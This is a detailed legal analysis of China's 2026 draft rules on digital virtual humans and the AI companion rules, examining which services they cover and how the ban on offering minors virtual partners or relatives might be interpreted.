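# China's proposed ban on virtual intimate relationships between digital humans and minors

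## The draft of April 2026 and the companion rules already in force

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for digital virtual humans, which are computer-made figures that look like people and may have a voice, mannerisms or a personality. One provision would forbid anyone to offer minors (people under 18) a "virtual intimate relationship" with such a figure, for example a virtual relative or partner. Another would forbid inducing minors to become addicted to these services. Separate rules for AI companion services already ban virtual intimate relationships in nearly the same words. The CAC and four other government bodies issued those rules a week after the draft, and they took effect on 15 July 2026.

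The April 2026 draft is the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comments), called the digital human draft here. The Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI interactive services, called the companion rules here, are already in force.

### Companions and avatars

A companion service is a program that imitates a personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its user. Two examples are Xingye, which the Shanghai company MiniMax launched in 2023, and Maoxiang, from ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin. Users pick or write a character, which may be a friend, a figure from a novel or a boyfriend, and then talk with it, sometimes for months. Much of the exchange is plain text or speech, and a companion service does not need a visible body.

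Digital virtual humans are mostly used for routine work. The lawyer 黄 writes in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* that retailers mainly use them for livestream selling, advertising clips and customer service. The law professor 陈 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, adds virtual idols, guides to government services, and figures that give emotional support to teenagers and old people. This last use overlaps with companion services. An AI companion with an animated human face is both a companion service and a digital virtual human, so both sets of rules would apply to it.

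### The regulator and the rank of its rules

In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of China's general internet rules that describes how the agencies divide the work of regulation (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). The CAC coordinates cybersecurity nationwide and enforces the rules on online content, the telecoms authority controls entry to the market, and the police pursue online crime. Agencies often jointly issue rules that cut across these fields. The CAC, the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator issued the companion rules together as Order No. 21, according to a Japanese law firm's translation (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

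Both texts are titled "measures" (*banfa*, 办法), a title used for both administrative regulations and departmental rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below the laws passed by the National People's Congress and its standing committee. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules within their own fields, and these rank below administrative regulations. The general internet rules of 2000 are also titled "measures" and are an administrative regulation, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The companion rules are departmental rules because five departments issued them as an order, and the digital human draft would be too if the CAC issued it in the same way.

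A departmental rule binds companies across China, but under the Legislation Law it can create new duties for citizens and companies only to carry out a higher law or a State Council decision. This is why such rules open with a list of statutes. For the digital human draft, the list includes the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English service. The first article of the companion rules names the same four.

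The draft's rank as a departmental rule also limits its penalties. In 2021 the State Council capped the fines such rules may set where no higher law yet covers the matter, at 100,000 yuan in general and 200,000 yuan for breaches that affect life and health and have caused harm. The draft sets its maximum fines at those caps. According to the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), Article 24 starts with warnings and correction orders. If a company refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities may suspend the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Fines rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan for breaches that endanger life and health with harmful results. Even the maximum, roughly $30,000, is negligible for a company of ByteDance's size, so suspension is the stronger deterrent.

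### What a draft binds

The draft for comment is not binding, so the CAC cannot fine a company for ignoring it. The digital human rules would regulate avatars only "if finalized", according to Mondaq. Existing rules already cover avatars, including those on synthetic media, labelling AI-generated content and personal information. Much of the draft applies these older rules to a new product. A company that clones an actor's face without permission already breaks the law.

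The companion rules went through the same stages a few months earlier, so the two timetables overlap:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | The CAC publishes a draft of the companion rules |
| 25 January 2026 | Comments on that draft close |
| 3 April 2026 | The CAC publishes the digital human draft |
| 10 April 2026 | Five bodies issue the final companion rules |
| 6 May 2026 | Comments on the digital human draft close |
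| 15 July 2026 | The companion rules take effect |

The December draft of the companion rules, which 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025) drew up alone, covered any AI product that imitated human personality, thinking and ways of speaking and that interacted emotionally with people. The final version covers only *sustained* emotional interaction, and it expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, study tools and scientific research, so long as they involve no such interaction. A homework tutor with a warm manner might have fallen under the December wording but most likely falls outside the final one. The digital human draft could also narrow, or widen, before it takes effect.

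Finalizing the draft could also take a long time. The five bodies issued the companion rules about eleven weeks after comments closed. Comments on the digital human draft closed seven months ago, and no final version appears to have been issued by early December 2026. On 5 August 陈 still described the text as a draft and urged the authorities to bring it into effect soon. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the draft's status as "processing consultation" and shows no event after 6 May.

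Seven months of silence is weak evidence that the CAC has dropped the plan. The CAC first released its revision of the general internet rules for comment in January 2021, then again in July 2026, after changes to the Cybersecurity Law and a round of public feedback.

### What the companion rules already require

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* calls the companion rules China's first regulations on AI companion services. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a state newspaper report by 郭 (2026), notes that the rules encourage providers to expand into care for young children, company for the elderly and support for people with special needs. But providers may not excessively flatter users of any age, draw them into emotional dependence, damage their real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions.

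*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describes the additional rules for minors: a restricted mode, a duty to identify which users are minors, and the ban on virtual partners and relatives. Providers may still offer children other kinds of companion service, but they need a guardian's consent for anyone under 14. For example, a 12-year-old may talk to an AI character that plays a friend or a storyteller if a parent agrees, but may not have a virtual boyfriend even with a parent's consent.

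The rules also require a provider that detects extreme distress in a user to respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If it finds a clear threat to life or a risk of heavy financial loss, it must intervene more actively and, if necessary, contact a guardian or an emergency contact. It also needs separate consent before it trains models on users' interaction data. 段 and colleagues expect this to disrupt the common practice of using such data unless the user opts out. A security assessment is compulsory when a provider launches or adds companion functions, when the technology changes significantly, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

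### The rest of the digital human draft

The digital human draft has 27 articles in five chapters: general provisions, protection of rights, service standards, supervision and liability, and supplementary provisions. Only a small part of it deals with minors. Most of the text covers whose face and voice a virtual human uses and whether viewers know what they are looking at. Article 13 requires a visible "digital human" (数字人) label for as long as the figure is on display. Article 7 requires a person's separate consent before anyone uses their sensitive personal information, such as facial features, to build a virtual human. If the person later withdraws consent, the virtual human must be removed. Other provisions protect the dead, as well as well-known stage names and online names, as 段 and colleagues report. The draft also bans the use of virtual humans to get past face or voice checks. Services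 able to sway public opinion or mobilise people would have to file their algorithms with the authorities, and Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* also lists security assessments among the proposed requirements.

The draft would impose duties on four groups: companies that provide virtual human services, companies that supply the underlying technology, organisations and individuals who use a service to make and publish content, and platforms that spread the content. The scope is this broad largely because the tools are cheap. The law professor Yu Xun (虞浔) argued in 中国之声's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a state radio report, that any ordinary user can now create and publish a digital human, so rules aimed only at large platforms would miss many of the people responsible. Ma objects that the draft distinguishes these groups but gives them broadly similar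 obligations, whatever their size or role.

In the same radio report, Tong Lihua (佟丽华), who directs a legal aid centre for young people in Beijing, supported regulation by citing cases abroad in which minors became absorbed in virtual partners and killed themselves. The worry behind the ban is therefore emotional attachment, also the main concern of the companion rules.

### Two bans on the same thing

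Since 15 July, a company that offers a 15-year-old an animated AI boyfriend has been breaking the companion rules. The draft would not change that, and it's not obvious what a second ban would add.

段 and colleagues read the companion rules as governing how an algorithm deals with people, and the digital human draft as governing the identity in which it appears and whether users might take it for a particular person. This distinction explains the provisions on faces, voices and the dead better than it explains the ban on virtual partners, since an invented boyfriend need not borrow anyone's identity. The lawyers also doubt that a visible body makes a companion more dangerous. They argue that users often put more of their feelings into text and voice alone, because a concrete figure leaves less to the imagination. They accept that risks build up as figures become more lifelike, but if they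 are right about text, an avatar is a poor reason for a separate ban.

The companion rules were not yet final on 3 April, so the CAC had no ban in force to refer to, and its drafters may simply have put the same protection into both texts. This is a guess from the dates, and the CAC could also have intended the second ban to reach further from the start.

The two bans use nearly identical words but cover different services. The companion rules apply to sustained emotional interaction with AI. The digital human draft also covers figures that a real person controls from behind the screen, and it does not generally require the interaction to be emotional or sustained. A human performer who plays a virtual girlfriend for teenage viewers might therefore fall under the draft's ban but not the one in the companion rules. How many such cases exist, and whether minors encounter them often enough to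 matter, depends first on which services the two definitions cover.

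## Which services count as digital virtual humans

The digital human draft covers services based on how a figure looks, while the companion rules cover them based on how a service treats its user. The draft's ban adds to the one in the companion rules only for services or people that the draft covers and the companion rules don't, so its effect depends on the exact wording of both.

### A figure with a human appearance

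The draft's supplementary provisions, in the Chinese text that 黄 reproduces, define a digital virtual human as a virtual figure that exists in the non-physical world and simulates human appearance. The figure is made with graphics, digital image processing, AI or similar technology, is driven by a real person or by computation, and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality.

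The term "non-physical" excludes robots. *虚拟数字人系列之一*, an older Han Kun overview by 何, 宋, 徐 and colleagues, likewise distinguishes digital humans from robots and androids with bodies by requiring that a digital human appear on a display. A figure in a virtual-reality headset would presumably still count, since it is an image even if it looks solid.

The list of technologies excludes very little, since AI is only one of the options and the list ends in *deng* (等), "and so on". A figure made with ordinary animation software can therefore qualify. The wording on how a figure is driven is just as broad. According to 黄, a real person usually drives a figure through motion capture and voice mapping, so that it moves and speaks as the performer does. Otherwise, a model generates the behaviour or the figure follows prewritten logic.

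Whether a service counts as a digital virtual human depends mostly on whether it simulates human appearance. A service with no picture can't do this, however human it sounds, and the definition treats voice as an optional feature of the figure. The figure need not be photorealistic, though. 黄 lists cartoon characters as one type of digital virtual human, and 何 and colleagues include the virtual singers Hatsune Miku and Luo Tianyi, who look like characters from Japanese animation. These are lawyers' classifications, and the draft itself gives no test for how closely a drawing must resemble a human being.

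A single feature from the definition's closing list is probably enough, because the Chinese text leaves the list open and joins its items with "or". Behaviour is one of those items, although Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, writes that digital humans simulate human appearance and behaviour, which would make behaviour a requirement. Interaction is also optional. 黄 counts figures for one-way display, such as a presenter in an advertising clip, though 何 and colleagues' older definition required interaction.

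According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, a separate clause slightly narrows the draft's scope to organisations and individuals that provide internet information services to the public in China through digital virtual humans. An avatar that trains a company's own staff would most likely fall outside that scope. Whether a service counts doesn't depend on its purpose or on any emotional element. CGTN mentions entertainment, livestreaming, customer service and education as fields the draft would reach, and both an avatar that sells shampoo and one that plays a girlfriend count as digital virtual humans.

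### A personality and sustained emotional interaction

In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, Article 2 of the companion rules covers the use of AI to offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction that imitates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication. Emotional care, company and support all count, whether provided through text, images, audio or video, and the article has no requirement about appearance.

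The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the December draft rested on "emotional interaction", a term that might need further clarification. The final text added care, companionship and support as examples. 段 and colleagues consider the added word "sustained" decisive because it leaves one-off exchanges with a customer service bot outside the rules and makes long-term emotional companionship a main target.

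Article 2 doesn't say how long "sustained" is. If a teenager talks to an AI boyfriend for six hours one night and never returns, a regulator could call that sustained because of its length, and the company could answer that no relationship developed. It makes more sense to judge a service by what it is built to do. A provider has to know before the first conversation whether the rules apply to it, because it must identify minors and block virtual partners from the start.

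The exclusions for customer service, study tools and similar services depend on the same test. A vocabulary app would lose its exclusion if it added a "study boyfriend" who remembers a pupil's bad day and asks about it the next day, regardless of the app's category in the app store.

### Hard cases

In the table, "yes" and "no" mean that the wording gives a clear answer, while "probably" means that the authorities could reject this reading. The columns show only whether each text covers the service, not whether the service offers a forbidden relationship, which depends on what makes a relationship intimate.

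| Service | Digital human draft | Companion rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI boyfriend in text only, no picture | No | Yes |
| AI companion with a voice and no picture | No | Yes |
| Talking 3D partner run by AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI partner drawn as a cartoon human | Probably yes | Yes |
| AI partner drawn as a cat | Probably no | Yes |
| Streamer behind a human-looking virtual face | Yes | Probably no |
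| Romance-game character with prewritten lines | Probably yes | Probably no |
| AI companion toy without a screen | No | Yes, if the emotional interaction is sustained |
| Shop assistant avatar that only answers questions | Yes | No |
| Text help bot for a bank | No | No |

The text-only boyfriend is harder to classify if the app shows a still portrait beside the chat. On a literal reading, he is a digital virtual human because the portrait simulates human appearance and the character has a personality and can interact. On a second reading, he is not, because a person or a computation has to *drive* the figure and nothing moves a still picture. The second reading fits 黄's account of driving better, but someone could reply that the model drives the character by writing his answers. The classification makes no difference to the ban, since the companion rules already cover him, but it would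 decide whether he needs the "digital human" label.

Because the draft requires a visible appearance, it leaves out text and voice companions, which 段 and colleagues consider at least as absorbing as visible ones. They say such companions meet emotional needs steadily, without the friction of real life. But the same commentary argues that a lifelike face, voice and expression lead users to feel they are dealing with a particular person, such as a celebrity or a dead relative, and that this markedly increases emotional dependence.

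These two claims are compatible if the extra danger comes from resemblance to someone the user already cares about, rather than from having a body. A copy of a pop star would then be riskier than a text-only version of the same character, but an invented cartoon boyfriend would not. The lawyers offer no measurements for either claim, so they give little reason to treat visible partners more strictly or more leniently than invisible ones.

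A cat character that talks like a devoted husband meets the companion rules' definition, which requires only the imitation of a human personality, but probably falls outside the draft's because he doesn't look human. A cat-eared girl with a human face and body would probably count under the draft. A fox who walks upright in a suit could go either way, so a designer might choose him to avoid the draft, but that choice would not exempt an AI service from the companion rules.

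Many streamers appear as an animated character that copies their expressions through a camera. The draft expressly includes figures driven by a real person, so it covers a streamer with a human-looking character. The companion rules apply where AI is used to imitate a personality. Software may track the streamer's face with AI, but the jokes, moods and affection come from a real person. A streamer who performs as a fox therefore probably falls outside both the draft and the companion rules. The case for applying the companion rules is much stronger if a language model writes the replies and the streamer only reads them aloud, because the personality that viewers respond to then comes largely from the model.

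Romance games raise a similar question without a live performer. In a typical game, the player follows a love story with an animated man whose lines writers and actors prepared in advance. The character appears on a screen, looks human and has a voice, and 黄 lists prewritten logic among the ways a computation can drive a figure. 黄 also reads Article 3 as requiring digital human services in fields such as games, medicine and education to follow those fields' rules too, which implies that the draft doesn't exempt games. The companion rules probably don't apply while the character only recites a script. They would apply if the studio connected the character to a language model and let it chat freely about the player's life, so an ordinary software update could bring an old game under the ban now in force.

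A talking plush toy has a body, so it isn't a digital virtual human, but Article 2 of the companion rules covers emotional interaction by audio and doesn't mention screens. 段 and colleagues treat children's companion toys as a typical case of embodied AI, a category with its own national standards on matters such as collisions and emergency stops. They add that one product can fall under several sets of rules. If a toy comes with a phone app that shows the same character as an animated child, the app could bring it under both the companion rules and the proposed rules on digital virtual humans.

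### What the draft would add to the ban

The draft adds almost no coverage of AI partners, because the companion rules already apply to any that can hold a lasting emotional conversation, whether or not they have a face. It mainly extends coverage to digital figures controlled by a real person and scripted characters that use no AI.

The ban might also cover one-way video, such as daily clips in which a virtual boyfriend looks into the camera and says good night to the viewer. He would count as a digital virtual human because interaction is optional under that definition, whereas the companion rules require it. But the ban concerns relationships, and it's a stretch to say that someone who watches a clip is in one. Dropping the word "sustained" probably matters less for the ban than for labelling, because few exchanges are both brief and intimate.

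A newer, higher-ranking proposal would regulate much of the same activity. On 18 September 2026, the 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026) published *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）*, draft State Council rules on minors' use of the internet. Article 4 would forbid network service providers to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. It does not require that the service use AI, appear human or involve sustained interaction. Article 10 would extend the prohibition to makers of smart devices and app stores. Comments closed on 17 October. The draft gives 2026 as the year the rules take effect but leaves the month and day blank.

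If the State Council adopts Article 4 unchanged, a platform that offers a teenager a virtual girlfriend would violate it, whether her words come from an AI, a script or a performer, and whether she looks like a human or an animal. Article 4 could also cover a company that pays someone to text a 15-year-old as a boyfriend without using an avatar, which neither of the other two texts covers. That depends on whether "virtual" means that the relationship exists only online or that the partner isn't a real person, which the proposal doesn't specify.

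The CAC wrote the ban into a third text, the September proposal, even though the companion rules had already been in force for two months. It seems to repeat the ban whenever it regulates a related field, so the wording in the digital human draft does not necessarily reflect a particular worry about visible bodies.

Local lawmakers have so far followed the companion rules. *成都新规获批* (单, 2026) reports that Sichuan's provincial legislature approved rules on 26 November for the city of Chengdu, which has more than three million minors. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and forbid providers of human-like AI interaction from offering minors virtual intimate relationships. This provision doesn't mention digital humans, so it would not change the legal status of the human streamer or the scripted game character.

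### Who is responsible for a partner avatar

The draft also differs from the companion rules in whom it would bind. The companion rules bind providers and, under Article 25, app stores, which must check an app's security assessment and filings and act against apps that break the rules. The draft would divide responsibility among four roles. Some of this has precedent in the deep synthesis rules, which have governed AI-generated media since January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that those rules already cover the generation of virtual figures and bind both providers and their technical supporters.

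If a 22-year-old student designs an AI girlfriend with an animated face on a companion app and posts clips of her on Douyin, the company that supplies the speech engine is a *technical supporter*. The app is the *provider*, and Douyin is the *distribution platform*. The student is a *service user* because she or he makes and publishes content with the app. People who watch the clips or talk to the character are users only in the everyday sense, for which 黄 uses a separate Chinese word, and they do not have a service user's duties.

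Technical supporters have the least direct contact with the public. They can also be required to file their algorithms, and providers must agree with them by contract who is responsible for content and data. Providers have the main responsibility. According to Ma, a provider that discovers illegal activity would have to verify identities, issue warnings, restrict functions or end the service. Where the risk is serious, it must suspend the service at once and deregister the virtual human. Platforms must keep the "digital human" label visible, and 陈 describes them as gatekeepers who continuously review content and stop anything that breaks the rules.

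The student would take on a surprising number of duties. 黄 reads Article 15 as requiring both providers and service users to monitor risks, prepare for emergencies, display anti-addiction prompts, combine technical with human review, and keep logs. 段 and colleagues likewise say that service users share the provider's duties to disclose the figure's identity, review content and respond to emergencies. The staff and technology need only match the scale of the operation, which should lighten the burden on a hobbyist. Even so, keeping logs for someone else's app would be much harder for a student than labelling a video.

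The student also can't see which users are minors. If a 15-year-old opens the app and starts a romance with the character, only the company has the account's age information and can refuse access. In 陈's summary, the draft divides liability between providers and service users by holding whoever actually controls the figure ultimately responsible. This works well for a streamer who speaks through an avatar, since the streamer decides every word. With an AI girlfriend, the student wrote the personality, but the company's model produces each reply and the company controls who may talk to her. The company is therefore better placed to check ages, though the student could still be at fault for advertising her to schoolchildren.

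If the student moved the character to a personal website that runs on a downloaded model, the student would become a provider under the draft, because its definition includes individuals. The companion rules would probably apply too. 贾 and 龙 noted that the December draft did not limit providers to companies or to businesses inside China, and the final Article 2 contains no such limit either. The student might also need a commercial telecoms licence if they charged for access or let visitors create their own digital humans, based on 黄's advice to retailers who plan to open such functions to the public.

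The draft most likely does not apply to an adult who builds a virtual partner and never shows it to anyone, because the scope clause covers services to the public. The app that supplies the tools still provides such a service, so the draft would bar it from offering a 16-year-old a virtual boyfriend, even one she designed herself. If she publishes him for her classmates, she becomes a service user, because the definition of that role has no minimum age.

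## What counts as a virtual intimate relationship

The ban covers only services that offer minors a "virtual intimate relationship", so other companion services can be legal for a 15-year-old. Neither the digital human draft nor the companion rules define the term beyond two examples, virtual relatives and virtual partners.

Later texts don't define the term either. The State Council proposal of September repeats the two examples. Chengdu's new rules, as 单 reports them, give no examples and refer providers to national and provincial rules. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the companion rules as a whole need better definitions, and recommend a general definition followed by a list. The ban on intimate relationships has a short list but no general definition.

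### The clause on minors

The digital human draft puts its protection of minors in the chapter on rights, according to Ma. As 中国之声 reported the wording, the draft forbids inducing minors to become addicted to digital human services. It also forbids offering minors any digital human service that

- provides virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships;
- induces excessive spending, induces religious belief, or does something similar;
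- contains information that may affect their physical or mental health, for example by leading them to imitate unsafe behaviour, violate social morality, experience extreme emotions or develop bad habits.

The item on relationships bans a type of service, so the authorities would not have to show that a particular conversation could harm a child. The item on harmful information depends on the content's possible effects. A virtual boyfriend that tells a 16-year-old to eat well and go to bed on time would break the ban on relationships, but probably not the one on harmful information.

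According to Digital Policy Alert, a parent or guardian would also have to give separate consent before anyone uses the personal information of a child under 14 to model a digital human, generate its image or build a scene. This consent would apply to the use of the child's data and would not allow anyone to provide the child with a virtual brother.

English-language news summaries were looser than the reported Chinese wording. According to Tuoi Tre News' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026), the draft bans services that could "mislead children or fuel addiction". CGTN wrote "harm" instead of "mislead". "Harm" is a fair summary of the item on health, but none of the items mentions misleading children. The recurring verb in the Chinese is *youdao* (诱导), to induce or lure, which is used for addiction, spending, religious belief and imitation.

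The CAC does use the ordinary word for misleading, *wudao* (误导), when it means that. Its December 2025 draft of the companion rules named misleading information as one way to induce users of any age into unreasonable decisions. The distinction matters because a clear label can correct a false belief, but a person can be lured without holding a false belief. The digital human draft would ban a virtual girlfriend for minors even if she were clearly labelled "digital human" and misled nobody.

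Translation also narrows the item on religion. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes services that promote "religious indoctrination". The Chinese phrase means inducing someone to take up a religion, so it could cover a virtual monk who gently invites a teenager to convert.

### From parental consent to a ban

Article 14 of the companion rules, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, contains the matching ban on virtual intimate relationships. The other items in the draft's clause appear in different parts of the companion rules or not at all. Article 8 forbids generating content for minors that may lead to unsafe imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits. This item doesn't mention social morality, but the article's opening requires all providers to respect it. Article 8 also bans illegal religious activity in general, but it has no rule against inducing religious belief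 in minors. Article 14 lets guardians set spending limits, and the general ban on emotional manipulation could cover some sales tactics.

The December 2025 draft did not ban virtual partners or relatives for minors. Article 12 instead required providers to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor "emotional companionship". 贾 and 龙 pointed out that this requirement covered everyone under 18, whereas the consent rule in the Personal Information Protection Law covers only children under 14.

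The final rules removed that option but also relaxed the rule for other companions, so a 16-year-old no longer needs a parent's permission under Article 14 for an AI friend. In December the difference between a friend and a boyfriend had no legal effect, since both required consent. Now the service's legality depends on that difference, so the missing definition matters much more.

Article 13 of the December draft would have banned services that simulated an elderly user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. The CAC dropped this ban from the final rules, which only call for providers to guide elderly users, warn them of risks and respond to their requests for help. Between December and April, the CAC also adopted a ban on simulated relatives for minors. Neither of the April texts explains why it made these changes.

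The December provision was about imitating relatives of a particular user, such as a widow's dead husband or a son who lives far away. The April texts use the term "virtual relatives" and don't mention any real person, so the ban most likely covers an invented grandmother as well as a copy of a real one.

### What the two examples imply

In the Chinese text, *deng* (等, "and so on") links the examples to the general term. Lawyers sometimes read *deng* as closing a list, but here a general term follows it, so the list is probably open-ended. A virtual fiancé, godmother or sworn brother would naturally fit the category too.

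The category can't be limited to romance, because relatives are one of the examples. It also can't include every emotional bond. Article 14 allows "other" companion services for children under 14 if a guardian agrees, and the companion rules apply only to sustained emotional interaction. If every sustained emotional bond were an intimate relationship, there would be no other companion services for a guardian to approve. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) similarly lists AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationship services as separate examples of what the rules cover.

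The ban is also separate from the rules on sexual content, which protect users of every age. Article 8 of the companion rules forbids generating content that spreads obscenity or pornography. The digital human draft would do the same. It also calls on organisations and individuals to resist content with sexual innuendo, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. According to 黄, the content duties are in Articles 11, 12 and 18 of the draft.

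Companion apps had problems with sexual content long before the ban was proposed. According to Sixth Tone, MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, and its product manager said 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of another chat app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors.

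The proposed ban covers non-sexual affection too. A virtual grandmother who only asks a child about school and dinner would still count as a virtual relative. A company that only removes sexual language from its AI boyfriends would therefore not comply, though it would reduce its risk under the older rules. Adults may have an AI wife, but the app may not generate pornography in her name.

### Four possible tests

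A regulator or a court could decide what else counts as intimate in at least four ways.

A *role test* classifies a character by its relationship to the user, such as mother, brother or girlfriend. It fits the two examples best because both are roles. It is also convenient for providers, who can check a character's profile, opening scene and advertising before anyone talks to it. But a company could get around the test by relabelling a boyfriend character as a "desk mate".

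A *content test* is based on what the two exchange, such as declarations of love, pet names, jealousy or promises to stay together for ever. It would cover the disguised desk mate but not a virtual father who only explains fractions, although "father" is plainly a relative's role.

Under a *duration test*, a relationship has to last. One flirtatious exchange isn't a relationship in ordinary language, and the companion rules already require sustained interaction. 段 and colleagues think duration decides whether those rules apply, but they don't propose it as a definition of intimacy. On its own, the test would cover far too much, including a chess coach a child talks to every day for a year. The digital human draft doesn't use the word "sustained" in its general scope, so the test has even less support there.

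A *belief test* depends on how the user sees the character. It could mean either that a child believes the character is a real person, or that the child knows it's a program and still regards it as a girlfriend. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre in Beijing, says that when users begin to confuse real and virtual bonds, the system should remind them, "This is a machine, not a real person."

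Reminding a child that the other party is a machine may do little if the child already knows. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, says in the People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) that children may gradually stop caring about the difference and care more about getting a response. The belief test would then have to rely on the child's feelings, which a provider can't observe directly. It would also make a company liable for a relationship it may not have offered, whereas both texts prohibit *providing* the relationship.

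The most convincing reading of the wording considers both the character's role and the content of its conversations. A service provides an intimate relationship if its character acts as the user's relative or partner, or accepts that role when the user offers it. The conversation is evidence of the role, even if the profile calls the character a desk mate. Duration and belief can help in doubtful cases, but neither is sufficient. The CAC could choose a stricter reading.

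### Where the tests disagree

In the table, "yes" means that the test would treat the relationship as intimate.

| Case | Role | Content | Duration | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual best friend | No | Only if the talk turns romantic or familial | Yes | No, if the user sees a friend |
| Older-sister tutor | Only if she plays the user's own sister | No | Yes, if lessons continue for months | Usually no |
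| Recreated dead parent | Yes | Usually yes | Yes, if the talks continue | Yes |
| One-off romantic story | Yes, if the user plays the lover | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Neutral assistant treated as a girlfriend | No, unless it accepts the role | Only if it plays along | Yes, if the talks continue | Yes |

There is a case for calling a best friend intimate, since a child may be more attached to a friend than to a cousin. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) uses "artificial intimacy" to cover both friendship and intimate relationships. But the same passage says that users look to chatbots for friendship "or even" intimate relationships, which treats the two as different. The companion rules also suggest a distinction, since they list companionship among the ordinary forms of emotional interaction and allow such services for children with consent.

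A digital friend can still cause the dependence that worries the regulator. One mother told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that she was glad at first that her son could chat with AI as he would with a good friend. Later he lost interest in playing outside and took his troubles to the AI rather than to his family. Her account alone can't establish that the chats caused the change. Even if they did, separate provisions already address addiction and emotional dependence, so there is no need to interpret "intimate relationship" as including friendship.

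Companies also seem to read the ban as covering romance but not friendship. In *AI陪伴新规满月* (Beijing News, 2026), a ninth-grade girl says her companion app recommended mostly romances in its adult mode and friendship stories in its minors' mode. *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes a study character in Xingye's minors' mode that let the user befriend a top student in a library.

A provider could therefore keep the role of friend and filter the dialogue. The filter should stop the digital human from proposing a romance, and probably also from saying things like "you don't need anyone but me", which would raise a problem under the rules on dependence even in a friendship.

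An AI maths tutor called "Sister Lin" is not a virtual relative merely because of the name. *Jiejie* (姐姐) means "older sister", but Chinese children also use it politely for young women they aren't related to. Viewers of Chinese children's television, for example, know the presenter Ju Ping as Sister Ju Ping.

A digital tutor becomes a virtual relative if the app says that she is the pupil's sister, grew up with the pupil and waits at home every evening. The ban mentions virtual relatives regardless of what they talk about, so it would cover her even if she talked only about algebra, whereas a test based on content would not. Like the "study boyfriend" in a vocabulary app, she would lose the exclusion for study tools once the bond became emotional and lasting.

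The safest solution for a provider is to block the family backstory and call the character "Teacher Lin" or "an older student". The provider shouldn't block every use of the word "sister", because a child has to be able to say "my sister is ill". The software must therefore distinguish between mentioning a relative and addressing the character as one.

Sixth Tone reports that Chinese users have recreated dead relatives by customising a companion's voice and personality. Suppose a widower does this for his 12-year-old daughter, who then talks to her "mother" every night. The companion takes the role of a relative, speaks with a mother's affection and continues the relationship over time. The girl may know that her mother is dead and still regard the voice as her mother's.

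Because the company provides a simulation of the woman, the wording gives little support to a father who argues that she was a real relative and that the service preserves a relationship instead of inventing one. His consent would have been enough under the December draft, but it isn't under Article 14, which has no exception for bereavement.

The duration test would allow a single farewell conversation, but the role test would not. A film of the mother probably doesn't amount to a relationship, because it plays without responding to the girl.

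Filtering the dialogue wouldn't help here, because the service is meant to provide a character who acts as a mother. A provider would have to refuse to create the character for a minor's account, but it might not recognise her as a mother from the profile, which could say only "Chen, 41, nurse" beside an uploaded voice sample. One app that Beijing News examined avoids this problem by not letting users create or edit any characters in its minors' mode, though this also rules out harmless ones, such as a dragon.

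**The one-off romantic story.** A teenager asks for a love story, plays one of the lovers for 40 minutes and closes the app. This resembles an intimate relationship in role and content, but fiction in duration and in what the teenager believes. It matters that the teenager plays a part, because in a romance between two other people, no character has an intimate role toward the user. The companion apps in the Beijing News test often addressed the user directly. One story, which the reporter found outside the minors' mode, began a week after "your" arranged marriage to a handsome 25-year-old.

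A single, self-contained story probably doesn't provide a relationship, because "relationship" implies some continuity. Relying heavily on this reading would be risky for a company, since a regulator could judge the service as a whole. An app that offers a different virtual husband every evening supplies virtual partners continuously, even though each story is short. If the same husband returns the next day and remembers the earlier story, the separate stories have become one relationship.

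For minors, a provider could tell romances in the third person, or cast the user as a friend or detective in second-person stories. It could also discard the character's memory when the story ends. Blocking the word "love" would be cruder and would make it hard to discuss *Romeo and Juliet*.

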